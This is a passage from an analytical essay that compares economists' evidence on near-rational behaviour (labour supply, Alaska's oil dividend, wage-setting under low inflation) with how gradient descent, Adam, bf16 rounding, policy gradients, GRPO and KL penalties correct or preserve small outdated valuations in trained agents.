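Chetty calculates that for someone deciding whether to work, ignoring a US tax change would often cost 5 to 10 per cent of income. Studies consistently find that such changes affect employment. The average elasticity is 0.25, and the bounds around each estimate are narrow. Economists had believed that taxes affect whether people work much more than they affect how long people work. After the correction, the two elasticities are similar, and the earlier difference may have arisen because mistakes about hours cost so much less.

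The tolerance is still an assumption. Chetty regards 1 per cent as a plausible benchmark, and the 0.5 per cent figure is the smallest tolerance that reconciles the studies, which may have disagreed for other reasons. Chetty also warns that the bounds are valid only if the model of work is correct, and the model leaves out limits on borrowing and the skills people gain by working. The correction also cannot explain why employment varies as much as it does over the business cycle.

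### The Alaska dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays a dividend every October to almost everyone who has lived in the state for at least a year. The amount depends on five years of the fund's income, local newspapers forecast it well in advance, and the state announces it by mid-September. Since people can anticipate the money, those who behave as the standard theory assumes should not change their spending when it arrives.

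Kueng (2018), in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, found that people correct errors only when they become costly. Kueng used bank and card transactions that a personal finance website recorded for its users between 2010 and 2014. The study compared about 1,400 Alaskan households, which each received a payment of around $2,000 a year, with about 2,200 households in the state of Washington. Within three months of the payment, the Alaskans spent an average of 25 cents of every dollar on services and non-durable goods. The fifth of households with the highest incomes spent 57 cents, and the fifth with the lowest incomes spent 11.

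A household loses less by spending the money at once if the payment is a small part of its budget. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year and receives $2,000. It could spend $12,500 every quarter, but if it spends the dividend on arrival it has $12,000 in each of three quarters and $14,000 in the other. Kueng (2015), in *Explaining Consumption Excess Sensitivity with Near-Rationality*, an earlier version of the study, shows that the loss is approximately

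3 × (γ/2) × (D/C)²

where D is the dividend and C is annual spending. With γ equal to 2, this household loses about 0.48 per cent, or $240 a year. A household that receives the same dividend but spends $100,000 a year loses only 0.12 per cent, or $120.

Kueng divided the households into five groups by the size of the payment relative to their spending.

| Payment as a share of annual spending | Share of payment spent within a quarter | Potential loss from spending it all at once | Estimated actual loss |
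|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 86% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| 2.8% | 53% | 0.24% | 0.07% |
| 3.9% | 38% | 0.46% | 0.07% |
| 5.7% | 26% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| 11.7% | 16% | 4.19% | 0.10% |

The potential loss is more than forty times as large in the last group as in the first, yet the estimated actual loss hardly changes. Households with more to lose came closer to the best plan, as near-rationality implies. The pattern also follows the square-root rule closely. If every household tolerated a loss of 0.07 per cent, the five groups would spend about 88, 54, 39, 27 and 13 per cent of the payment.

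But the same numbers have a simpler interpretation. Multiplying the first two columns of the table shows that the first four groups each spent an extra 1.5 per cent of their annual budget, and the last group an extra 1.9 per cent. Households might spend about that much on a treat whenever the dividend arrives. A larger payment would then lead to a smaller percentage response even if nobody's behaviour depended on the loss.

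### Other explanations for the Alaskan spending

Households that are short of cash are an exception to the pattern. Among the quarter of households for whom the payment was largest relative to spending, those with the least money in the bank spent about 25 cents of each dollar, while those with the most showed no measurable response. Theory predicts this difference, because a family that cannot borrow may be spending less than it would like, and so has good reason to spend more when the money comes. Alaskan law also bars people from using future dividends as collateral for a loan. For these households, spending the payment is not necessarily a mistake.

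Most of the richer households had enough savings to spread the money over the year, so a shortage of cash can't explain their spending. Kueng also considers whether they were waiting to be sure of the amount, but then spending should have risen before October, as the uncertainty fell, and it didn't. Inattention is a poor explanation too, because households that reconsidered their plans only occasionally would respond only to news about the dividend, and that news is small and can be good or bad. These households responded to the whole payment.

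Spending differs from consumption, since someone who buys a coat in October will wear it all winter. Kueng therefore looked at groceries and restaurant meals separately, and both rose after the payment. Spending on non-durable goods did not fall in later months to compensate.

Hsieh (2003) had studied the same dividend with survey data and found no response in spending, which economists took as evidence that people handle large, regular payments well. Kueng reproduced the result and attributed much of it to errors in the incomes that people reported. Over more years of the same survey, households spent about 8 cents of each dollar. That is much less than users of the finance website spent, partly because the survey records payments less accurately and partly because its Alaskan households have lower incomes.

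The website's users are not typical Alaskans: their average age is 32 and their average after-tax income is about $100,000. The richer households also differ from the poorer ones in more ways than the size of their losses, although the pattern remains after Kueng allows for age, income and savings. The dividend had been arriving since 1982, but after nearly thirty years of practice, the households with little to lose still did not smooth their spending.

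### Firms and low inflation

Inflation can serve as a test because it makes the same error more expensive over time. In *Near-Rational Wage and Price Setting and the Long-Run Phillips Curve*, Akerlof, Dickens and Perry (2000) suggest that many firms largely or entirely ignore inflation when it is low. A firm that ignores inflation sets its wages and prices too low for the coming period. The error does not build up from year to year, because the firm starts each time from the wages other firms actually paid.

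In one version of the model, the loss has a slope of zero when inflation is zero, and then grows almost exactly with the square of the inflation rate.

| Inflation | Profit lost by ignoring it, demand elasticity 3 | Profit lost by ignoring it, demand elasticity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 2% | 0.16% | 0.50% |
| 3% | 0.36% | 1.14% |
| 5% | 1.03% | 3.32% |

For comparison, demand for a typical firm's product changes enough each year to require a 10 per cent change in the firm's size, and a firm that failed to adjust would lose about 10 per cent of its profit. A manager dealing with changes that large might reasonably put off adjusting for 2 per cent inflation.

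In the model, each firm has its own limit on the losses it will tolerate. As inflation rises, more firms pass their limits and start taking full account of inflation. The weight that firms as a whole give to expected inflation should therefore be low when inflation is low and approach 1 when it is high.

Akerlof and colleagues tested this on US data from 1954 to 1999. They compared 77 quarters in which inflation had averaged less than 3 per cent over the previous five years with 77 in which it had averaged more than 4 per cent. In the low-inflation quarters, an extra percentage point of expected inflation raised wage growth by 0.29 points and price growth by 0.25. In the high-inflation quarters, the figures were 0.85 and 1.00. These are averages over several hundred versions of the equations. The expectations came from surveys, which makes it less likely that people failed to foresee inflation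 when it was low and suggests that they expected it but acted on only part of it.

They also estimated the model in 218 versions, about 30 of which produced no stable answer. Nearly all the others implied that unemployment would be lower with moderate inflation than with none, and the estimated gain was less than a percentage point in only twelve. The gain arises because firms that ignore inflation set lower wages and prices than they otherwise would, so the same amount of money in the economy supports more jobs.

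None of this measures how much loss a firm will accept. The data could not separate how much firms' limits vary from the shape of their costs or the sensitivity of their customers, since all three affect wages in much the same way. Akerlof and colleagues also say they know of "no strong evidence either for or against" the idea that some firms ignore inflation. They looked for some by asking pay specialists to recommend raises in hypothetical cases. The answers implied that wages would rise by about 0.74 points for each point of inflation, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a full one-point rise.

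### What the discussants said

The paper appeared with comments from other economists, several of whom accepted the pattern but doubted the explanation. Truman Bewley, who had interviewed employers about pay, pointed out that most workers get a raise each year as they move up their firm's pay scale. When inflation is 2 per cent, those raises may be enough to protect their standard of living, so the firm can leave the scale unchanged. When inflation outpaces the raises, living standards fall and workers get angry, so the firm has to raise the scale. Pay would then respond weakly to low inflation and strongly to high inflation without anyone making a mistake.

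Alan Blinder objected that people should learn over time as well as from high inflation. If firms that ignore inflation pay less than others, their workers should eventually notice that their neighbours earn more. The objection is reasonable, but the first low-inflation period in the data lasted fifteen years and the response was still weak on average, so any learning was slow. Blinder also noted that shoppers often overlook improvements in quality and so overestimate inflation, which would make them give it too much weight.

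Edmund Phelps and Robert Gordon asked whether other changes in the economy could account for low unemployment in the 1990s. William Dickens replied that an earlier analysis had found that the weight on inflation in the equation changed over the decades, while the rest of the equation stayed almost the same. Phelps's factors, such as interest rates and productivity, should have changed the rest of the equation instead. This answers part of the criticism, but it does not show whether firms overlook inflation or, as Bewley suggested, don't need to respond to it.

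Wage contracts offer more direct evidence. In the late 1960s, about a quarter of US workers covered by collective bargaining had contracts that tied pay to the cost of living. The share was about 60 per cent between 1975 and 1985 and fell to 40 per cent by 1990, after inflation had come down. Olivier Blanchard added that such clauses usually take effect only once inflation passes a set level. These contracts have an explicit threshold, but the parties chose it deliberately rather than through oversight. Akerlof and colleagues also recognise that workers may want these clauses more when inflation is high because high inflation is less predictable.

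### A threshold or a gradual response?

If people tolerate losses only up to a limit, they should ignore an error until the loss reaches that limit and then correct it. Group averages cannot show whether this happens. The steady decline in spending across the Alaskan groups might mean that every household spends a little less of the payment as the stakes rise. It might also mean that each household either spends the whole payment or spreads it all out, and that more households spread it when the stakes are higher.

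These possibilities imply quite different losses. Kueng estimates the actual loss by squaring a group's average response, which is correct if the households in the group behave alike. But if 16 per cent of the last group spent the whole payment and the others spread theirs perfectly, the group's average loss would be 0.67 per cent instead of 0.10. A similar split in the first group would give a loss of only 0.08 per cent. The two groups' losses would then no longer be nearly equal, and some households would be making a fairly expensive mistake.

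A gradual response could have several causes. Christopher Sims, another discussant, suggested that people can process only a limited amount of information, so they react weakly and slowly to signals that matter little and strongly to those that matter more. On this view, the loss from an error need not pass a fixed threshold before people correct it. They might eventually correct even an error that causes only a small loss if conditions stayed the same for long enough.

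The studies also do not point to a common limit on the losses that agents tolerate. The losses in Alaska are about 0.1 per cent of a household's spending if its members behave like the group average, whereas the studies of working hours can be reconciled only if people tolerate losses of 0.5 per cent of earnings. In the inflation model, a firm could lose 1 per cent or more of its profit before it was almost certain to respond, depending on how sensitive its customers were to price. These figures are shares of different things and depend heavily on the models behind them, so none is a safe guide to what another agent would tolerate.

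The evidence does support the weaker claim that behaviour tends to be closer to optimal when more is at stake. Most of it compares rich households with poor ones, or the 1970s with the 1960s, so differences other than the size of the loss may explain some of the pattern. If small errors last because correcting them is costly, as in Mankiw's model, they should be much less likely to last where correction is free.

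## Does training respond to the size of a loss or to its slope?

AI training usually has no counterpart to Mankiw's menu cost. The training algorithm takes a step after every batch of attempts anyway, so correcting an error adds almost no computation. A step that removes a tiny error takes as much computation as one that removes a large error, and the algorithm doesn't check whether the improvement is large enough to justify the step.

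Gradient descent, the simplest method, changes each internal number by the slope of the loss multiplied by a fixed fraction, called the step size or learning rate. In the keys example, the loss is d² and its slope is 2d, so the loss is second-order in the gap d but the slope is first-order. Shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the loss 10,000 times smaller but the slope only 100 times smaller.

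### The half-life of a gap

Suppose training directly adjusts the share of time that the agent spends on keys, with a step size of 0.01. Each step then changes the gap to

d − 0.01 × 2d = 0.98d

The gap halves in about 34 steps whether it began at 0.1 or at 0.001, because a smaller gap gets a proportionally smaller step. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a general form of the same rule in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, where each step without noise multiplies a small deviation by one minus the product of the step size and the curvature.

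A firm that tolerated a loss of 0.0001 would stop adjusting at a gap of 0.01. Gradient descent takes 114 steps to shrink the gap from 0.1 to 0.01, and another 114 to shrink it to 0.001. Selection in the coin market, by contrast, took far longer to remove smaller errors. Selection shifts wealth between traders at a rate that depends on the loss, whereas gradient descent changes the agent itself at a rate that depends on the slope.

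Akerlof and Yellen's argument therefore does not apply directly to plain gradient training, where being only slightly wrong does not protect an outdated valuation from correction.

### When cheap errors do last

An old value can last if the loss is nearly flat. If the loss is only 0.001 times the squared gap between the current value and the best one, each gradient descent step of size 0.01 multiplies the gap by 0.99998, and halving it takes about 34,700 steps. In general, the half-life is roughly 0.69 divided by the product of the step size and the curvature, so it doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

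Two errors that produce the same loss can therefore last for very different times. A gap of 0.1 on this flatter loss function produces a loss of 0.00001, as does a gap of about 0.003 on the original function. The gap on the flatter function takes a thousand times as long to halve.

The table follows an agent that starts with a gap of 0.1 and trains for 2,000 steps.

| Loss | Steps to halve the gap | Loss at the start | Gap after 2,000 steps | Loss after 2,000 steps |
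|---|---|---|---|---|
| d² | 34 | 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1d² | 346 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.01d² | 3,465 | 0.0001 | 0.067 | 0.000045 |
| 0.001d² | 34,657 | 0.00001 | 0.096 | 0.000009 |

The flattest loss preserves the old value best, but the third row ends with the largest loss. Training has removed the errors that would have caused more loss, and errors on flatter losses never caused much. With a starting gap of 0.1, the loss after 2,000 steps is at most about 0.000046, whatever the curvature, and doubling the length of training halves that limit. This limit is a kind of slack in Carlsmith's sense, set by the length of training and the step size.

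A larger step size would speed up correction only up to a point. Zhou and colleagues show that gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, because each step then lands farther from the minimum than it started. Training adjusts a network in many directions at once, and the direction with the largest curvature limits the step size for all of them. If one direction has the loss d² and another has 0.001d², the step size has to stay below 1, and the gap in the second direction takes at least 346 steps to halve.

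### Noise hides small gaps

Training estimates the slope from a limited batch of attempts, so every step contains some random error. Suppose the error in the slope has a standard deviation of 1, which is five times the true slope at a gap of 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the agent never settles exactly. Its behaviour scatters around the new best share with a variance of

0.01² / (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.0025

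or a standard deviation of about 0.05. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) explains that this kind of variance grows with the step size and falls as the curvature or the batch size increases. *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions and for small steps, the path behaves like a random process with a fixed spread around the optimum. Its formula also gives 0.05 here.

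Anyone who observed the agent only once could easily miss a gap of 0.01. An agent at 0.25 might be on its way down from 0.30, or it might have settled at 0.20 and drifted up. But the scatter is centred on 0.20, so a settled agent undervalues keys as often as it overvalues them. An agent with a lasting attachment to keys would overvalue them on average. Averaging the agent's behaviour over 10,000 steps would reduce the random error to about 0.005, which is small enough to reveal a bias of 0.02.

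Noise can even erase an old value that the slope alone would not have corrected. With the loss 0.001d² and equally noisy gradients, random steps would typically move the agent by 0.1 within 100 steps, which is the distance between the old share and the best one. The old value is safer if noise is weaker in flat directions. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) found this pattern in image networks trained without batch normalisation, a common stabilising technique. Almost all the variance of the gradient lay in a few sharp directions. If the variance of the noise falls in proportion to the curvature, the agent on the flat loss again scatters by about 0.05, but the scatter takes a thousand times as long to build up.

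*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) describes a similar difference in a network with only 386 parameters. In the experiment, 1,000 training runs started from the same trained network and spread apart. The spread levelled off in some directions but was still changing in others when the runs ended.

### How Adam changes the step

Language models rarely train with plain gradient descent. The usual choice is Adam, an algorithm that keeps running averages of each internal number's slope and squared slope and uses them to rescale its steps. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, show that if both averages cover the same stretch of training, the size of Adam's step is

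learning rate / √(1 + σ²/m²)

where m is the average slope and σ measures how noisy it is. The direction depends only on the sign of m. Multiplying every slope by a thousand would multiply m and σ equally and leave the step unchanged. *ZEMA* (2026) gives a plainer reading, in which the step reflects how consistently different batches agree on the direction. If they are equally likely to point either way, the step is zero.

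Without noise, Adam would take a full step however gentle the slope. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would close a gap of d = 0.1 in about 100 steps whether the loss was d² or 0.001d², so a flatter loss would not slow the correction.

Noise brings some protection back. At a gap of 0.1, the slope of d² is 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives about 20 per cent of a full step. The slope of 0.001d² is only 0.0002, which gives 0.02 per cent of a full step against the same noise. But if the noise is also a thousand times weaker, the step returns to 20 per cent. Under Adam, then, a cheap error lasts when the batches barely agree on which way to correct it. (The calculation is approximate, since Adam's running average of the slope is itself noisy.)

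Adam's adjustment for noise matters in practice. Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models to compare Adam with simpler methods. One simpler method used only the sign of the average slope, so it took full steps however noisy the slope was. Even when that method was carefully tuned, Adam matched its final performance with three-quarters of the training.

Adam only partly removes the effect of curvature, because it rescales the step for each parameter separately, whereas a flat direction usually combines many parameters. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* that even newer optimisers, which account for some of these combinations, tend to take steps of similar size in every direction. These steps are too small in flat directions and sometimes too large in sharp ones.

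### A threshold from rounding

In some training, errors below a certain size do go uncorrected, but the cause is rounding. To save memory, developers often store a network's weights, its adjustable numbers, in a 16-bit format called bf16 that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.2, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so rounding to the nearest one erases any change smaller than half that distance.

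Rounding is the closest thing in training to Mankiw's menu cost. If the keys agent's share were stored as a bf16 number, plain gradient descent would stop changing it once the gap fell below about 0.024, because each update would be rounded away. The share would stay at about 0.224, with a loss of 0.0006. On the flatter loss of 0.001d², it would never leave 0.30.

Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, found the problem in models that control robots. In 4 of 12 open codebases, a default or recommended recipe trained whole weight matrices in bf16 without keeping a more precise copy. In Singh's own runs without the copy, rounding erased at least 79 per cent of updates at every check. For one model, keeping the copy raised success on simulated tasks from 89.0 to 97.7 per cent, and from 5.1 to 80.9 per cent at a learning rate ten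 times lower. The problem was hard to see in the training loss, which at the lower rate still fell to 0.25 without the copy, compared with 0.19 with it.

Rounding erases a step that is too small relative to the weight it changes. With plain gradient descent, the updates from the smallest slopes are the most likely to be lost. Adam can take a fairly large step to correct an error that barely raises the loss, so rounding may erase a valuable correction while keeping a trivial one.

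Reinforcement learning for language models usually keeps a precise copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded version that generates the model's attempts. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that this rounded version lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. In one test on logic puzzles, a single step raised an unrounded model's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the rounded model was still at 0.19 after three steps. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) calls the effect "weight sticking" and recommends random rounding, which gives even a small update some chance of changing the stored weight. Gao and Gao found that random rounding usually improved results if the training algorithm also computed its slopes from the rounded model.

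If training keeps a precise copy of the weights, rounding mostly delays a correction. The delay grows as the learning rate falls, so if developers lower the rate towards zero at the end of training, the last corrections may never reach the model that people use.

### Flat directions in large networks

How far old values can persist in real networks depends largely on how flat the loss is, and researchers have long known that it is nearly flat in most directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within a few of the sharpest directions, and suggested that learning might happen mostly there. If so, training would hardly change a valuation that lay in the other directions.

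Later work suggests the opposite. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) reports that when training was confined to the sharpest directions, the loss stopped falling while it was still high, but training without those directions worked as well as usual. The gradient in the sharp directions apparently came mostly from noise between batches.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss of a language model to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Training bounces between the sides while it moves slowly downstream. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), larger steps move training along the river faster, and cutting the step size later stops the bouncing. Zhu, Hu and colleagues likewise attribute most of the reduction in loss to slow,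 steady progress in flat directions. They trained models with 130 million to 1.3 billion weights faster by taking larger steps in those directions. The speed-up suggests that standard training leaves some useful corrections in flat directions unfinished.

These corrections may matter more together than separately. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* found that, in one image network, the curvatures close to zero added up to almost half of the total. A network could therefore lose a fair amount of performance through thousands of errors that each have almost no effect.

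Reinforcement learning seems to change flat directions too. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Reinforcement learning made most of its changes outside the weights that contribute most to a layer's strongest patterns, whereas training on worked examples concentrated on those weights. Training only the other weights, along with the smallest weights in the model, gave results close to those of full training. Training only the weights behind the strongest patterns worked worst.

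They argue that reinforcement learning therefore moves in directions of low curvature. They did not measure the curvature directly, because that would have taken too much computation, and relied instead on earlier evidence that disturbing the weights that reinforcement learning avoids changing sharply reduces performance. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) gives some related support from a network's internal activity. Across five models and six tasks, the directions that reproduced the gains from reinforcement learning lay mostly where that activity normally varies little. *GCPO* (2026) adds that individual updates sometimes move into the dominant directions, often shortly before performance falls.

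A direction in weight space that is flat for predicting text may be steep for earning reward. Flatness in pretraining therefore doesn't protect an old value from later training unless the new reward is also flat in that direction. Reinforcement learning could also leave a value largely intact if it is stored in weights that this training tends not to update, for reasons that have little to do with how small a loss the value causes.

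### Directions with no slope at all

Belrose and Scherlis also trained a network with 4,810 weights to recognise handwritten digits and calculated how a small change in its starting weights would affect its final ones. In about 3,000 directions, training left the change almost intact. Changing the trained network's weights in these directions had practically no effect on its answers for new digits from the same collection, but clearly affected its answers for images with inverted colours or random noise.

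This is good evidence that training can leave old material in place when it makes no difference to the task. But the network was tiny, and the old material was random starting values rather than something the network had learned to value.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can remove a value even when the loss has no slope. At one setting that Zhou and colleagues use for pretraining, with a learning rate of about 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, a weight that nothing else affected would halve in about 7,100 steps. In Gao and Gao's reinforcement learning, with a learning rate of one millionth and a decay of 0.01, it would take about 69 million steps, and their runs lasted at most 500 steps. An unused value might therefore fade during pretraining, but it would survive this kind of reinforcement learning almost unchanged.

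### A valuation is not one number

The half-life calculations treat a valuation as a single number that training can adjust independently. In a network, a valuation probably depends on many weights that each affect other things too. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured curvature in language models with up to 100 billion weights. They found that a common shortcut, which treats the curvature of each block of weights separately, can produce errors as large as the quantity it estimates. A researcher therefore can't tell how long a valuation will last by examining only one part of the network.

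The result changes when training adjusts even two numbers. Suppose the share of time the agent spends on keys is the sum of an old liking for keys, which starts at 0.30, and a newer adjustment based on counting chests, which starts at 0. The slope is the same for both, so gradient descent lowers them equally and stops with the liking at 0.25 and the adjustment at −0.05.

The agent now spends the right share of its time on keys, 0.20, and loses no reward. But half of its excess liking for keys remains, and further training will not reduce it, because the reward depends only on the sum. If the adjustment failed in some new setting, the agent would go back to spending 0.25 of its time on keys. Correct behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence that training has corrected the underlying valuation.

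The calculations also assume that the agent can move gradually from 0.30 to 0.20, earning slightly more at each step. An agent that has to choose between whole plans may have no such path.

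## What happens when training must choose between an old plan and a new one?

Suppose the keys agent must commit to one of two fixed schedules before it enters a maze. It can spend 0.30 of its time on keys, as it used to, or 0.20, which is now best. The old schedule earns 0.01 less. The agent can't choose anything in between, so training can only change how often it picks each schedule.

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to follow whichever plan scores better in its attempts. When the new plan is only slightly better, how long the old one lasts depends on how fast this shift happens.

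### How fast the odds shift

A common design, called softmax, gives each plan a score and a probability proportional to e raised to that score. The odds between two plans then depend only on the difference between their scores.

One way of updating the scores is the natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. Under this rule, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows, each plan's score rises at every step by the step size times the plan's return. If the old plan earns c less than the new one and the step size is η, then

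log(odds after t steps) = log(odds at the start) − η·c·t

This is the law of the coin market, where the log of the wealth ratio fell by a fixed average amount per toss.

Suppose the odds start at 99:1 for the old plan and training has to bring them to 1:99. The log odds must fall from 4.6 to −4.6, a total of 9.19. With a step size of 1 and a loss of 0.01, this takes about 919 steps. If the two schedules were 0.21 and 0.20, the loss would be 0.0001 and the change would take about 91,900 steps. A gap one-tenth as wide lasts a hundred times as long, whereas adjusting the share directly closed small and large gaps at the same rate.

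Plain softmax training is slower still when one plan dominates. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), each plan's score changes in proportion to the plan's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. At odds of 99:1, the new plan's reward is clearly above the average, but its probability is only 0.01, while the old plan has a probability of 0.99 but a reward almost equal to the average, since that average comes mostly from the old plan. Both scores barely move, so the odds shift at about one-fiftieth of the natural-gradient rate.

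| Reward lost by the old plan | Steps from 99:1 to 1:99, natural gradient | Steps from 99:1 to 1:99, plain softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 919 | about 10,800 |
| 0.0001 | 91,900 | about 1,080,000 |

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a simulation in which plain softmax training, from an unlucky start, spent about 8 million steps near an inferior option before it escaped.

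Language-model training follows neither rule exactly, since many plans share the same weights and Adam rescales the steps. But under both rules, an error that raises the loss only slightly eventually disappears, though it takes longer to do so than one that raises the loss a lot.

### A plan has to appear before training can reinforce it

These calculations use the average return of each plan, but real training sees only the attempts the agent makes. At odds of 99:1 in favour of the old plan, a batch of eight attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of including the new one. At 9,999:1, the chance is below 0.1 per cent. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that a plan with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because training has nothing to amplify.

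Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a text game where a key normally opens a locked chest four times in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and the agent needs a hammer. When the key fails, the agent sees only that nothing happened, and a single failure could be bad luck. If 5 per cent of locks have changed, the best plan is to try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

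The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games generated by a scripted player, which let them control how often the models saw anyone switch tools. When switching was common, reinforcement learning made the models better at judging when to switch. The probability of choosing the hammer rose from 56 to 77 per cent after two failures and fell from 22 to 10 per cent after one failure, when switching was still premature.

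When switching was rare, training usually preserved the old habit. Of the training runs with small groups of attempts, 9 of 10 learned to switch if the scripted player had switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 did if it had switched in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training even removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had given the hammer, because using the key usually worked and so kept being rewarded.

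The number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win predicted whether a run learned to switch. A run with about 35 such groups had a 50% chance, and one with about 80 had a 90% chance. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded at a level of rarity where none had before.

The hammer would have been just as useful in the runs that never learned to use it. An old plan can therefore survive even when keeping it loses a good deal of reward, because the agent hardly ever tries the alternative. This complicates the near-rationality argument, since finding an outdated habit in a trained model doesn't show that the habit lost little reward.

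The experiment also shows that networks are less rigid than a list of separate plans, because a network can learn a plan it has never tried in one situation if similar plans have succeeded elsewhere. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools for all nine rules tested, and 138 learned to switch for none. In one run, the model never tried the switch on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

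### Dividing rewards by their spread

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures the spread of rewards. Because of this division, an error that lowers reward only slightly can still produce a strong training signal to correct it.

Suppose seven attempts in a group of eight use the old plan and earn 0.99, while one uses the new plan and earns 1. After the division, the new plan's attempt counts as 2.65 and each of the others as −0.38. These values would be the same if the old plan earned 0.9999 or 0.5. In very large groups where nothing else affected the rewards, plain softmax training with a step size of 1 would go from choosing the old plan 99% of the time to choosing the new one 99% of the time in about 20 steps, however slightly the new plan's reward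 exceeded the old plan's.

Usually other things also affect the rewards. Suppose an attempt earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the old plan is right 79 per cent of the time and the new plan 80 per cent. The rewards then have a spread of about 0.4, mostly from successes and failures unrelated to the choice of plan. Dividing by this spread raises the average difference between the plans from 0.01 to about 0.025. If the difference were 0.0001, it would rise to only 0.00025, so the smaller error would again be a hundred times harder to remove. The division makes a tiny loss count fully only when that loss is the main thing that distinguishes the attempts.

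*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticised the division for a different reason. Rewards vary little on questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, so dividing by the spread gives those questions extra weight. The paper calls this a difficulty bias, and its revised method, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out.

The extra weight has some benefits, though. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports a simulation with 6,000 problems in which GRPO improved success on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. Bay and Yearick also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a problem is proportional to the spread, while the size of Dr. GRPO's is proportional to the square of the spread. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the spread is about 0.33, so GRPO's update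 is about three times as large as Dr. GRPO's.

Neither method learns anything from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail. Bay and Yearick use the success rates recorded for 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would fall into one of these two cases. Those groups would put no pressure on an old plan that fails slightly more often than a new one.

### A penalty for leaving the old model

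In the cases so far, an error that adds little loss has only delayed the old plan's replacement. If training also penalizes departures from an earlier model, the old plan can stay in place permanently.

The usual penalty is a weight w multiplied by the KL divergence, another name for the relative entropy that measured the mistaken trader's losses. Here it measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model. If the old plan costs c, has a probability of q now and had a probability of q₀ in the earlier model, training maximises

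−c·q − w·[q·log(q/q₀) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the best value of q the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(q₀/(1 − q₀)) − c/w

The best odds are therefore the earlier odds multiplied by exp(−c/w). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result for any number of possible outputs. The table uses a penalty weight of 0.1 and earlier odds of 99:1.

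| Cost of the old plan | Best odds for the old plan | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99:1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 90:1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 36:1 | 0.097 |
| 0.46 | 1:1 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.0045:1 | 0.0045 |

The preference reverses when the loss from keeping the old plan reaches about 0.46, which is w times the logarithm of the earlier odds. The agent nearly always keeps the old plan when the loss is well below that level and nearly always drops it when the loss is well above. This is a gradual version of the threshold economists use when they assume that people ignore losses below a certain size. As in the table of flat losses, medium-sized errors end up losing the most reward.

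The threshold depends heavily on the weight developers choose, and also on how strong the old preference was. With a weight of 0.001, the threshold falls to 0.0046, and a loss of 0.01 reduces the odds to 0.0045:1. With a weight of 0.1 and earlier odds of 999:1, the loss from the old plan would have to reach 0.69 before the preference reversed.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the earlier model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. Training without a KL penalty in effect counts the same evidence again at every step, so even a slight disadvantage in the old plan eventually overwhelms the prior. With the penalty, the evidence counts once, and further training brings the agent closer to the same compromise between prior and evidence.

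Developers can also reset the penalty by periodically replacing the earlier model with the current one. If training reaches the best odds before each reset, n rounds multiply the old plan's original odds by exp(−n·c/w). With a weight w of 0.1 and a cost c of 0.01, the old plan would lose its majority after 46 rounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

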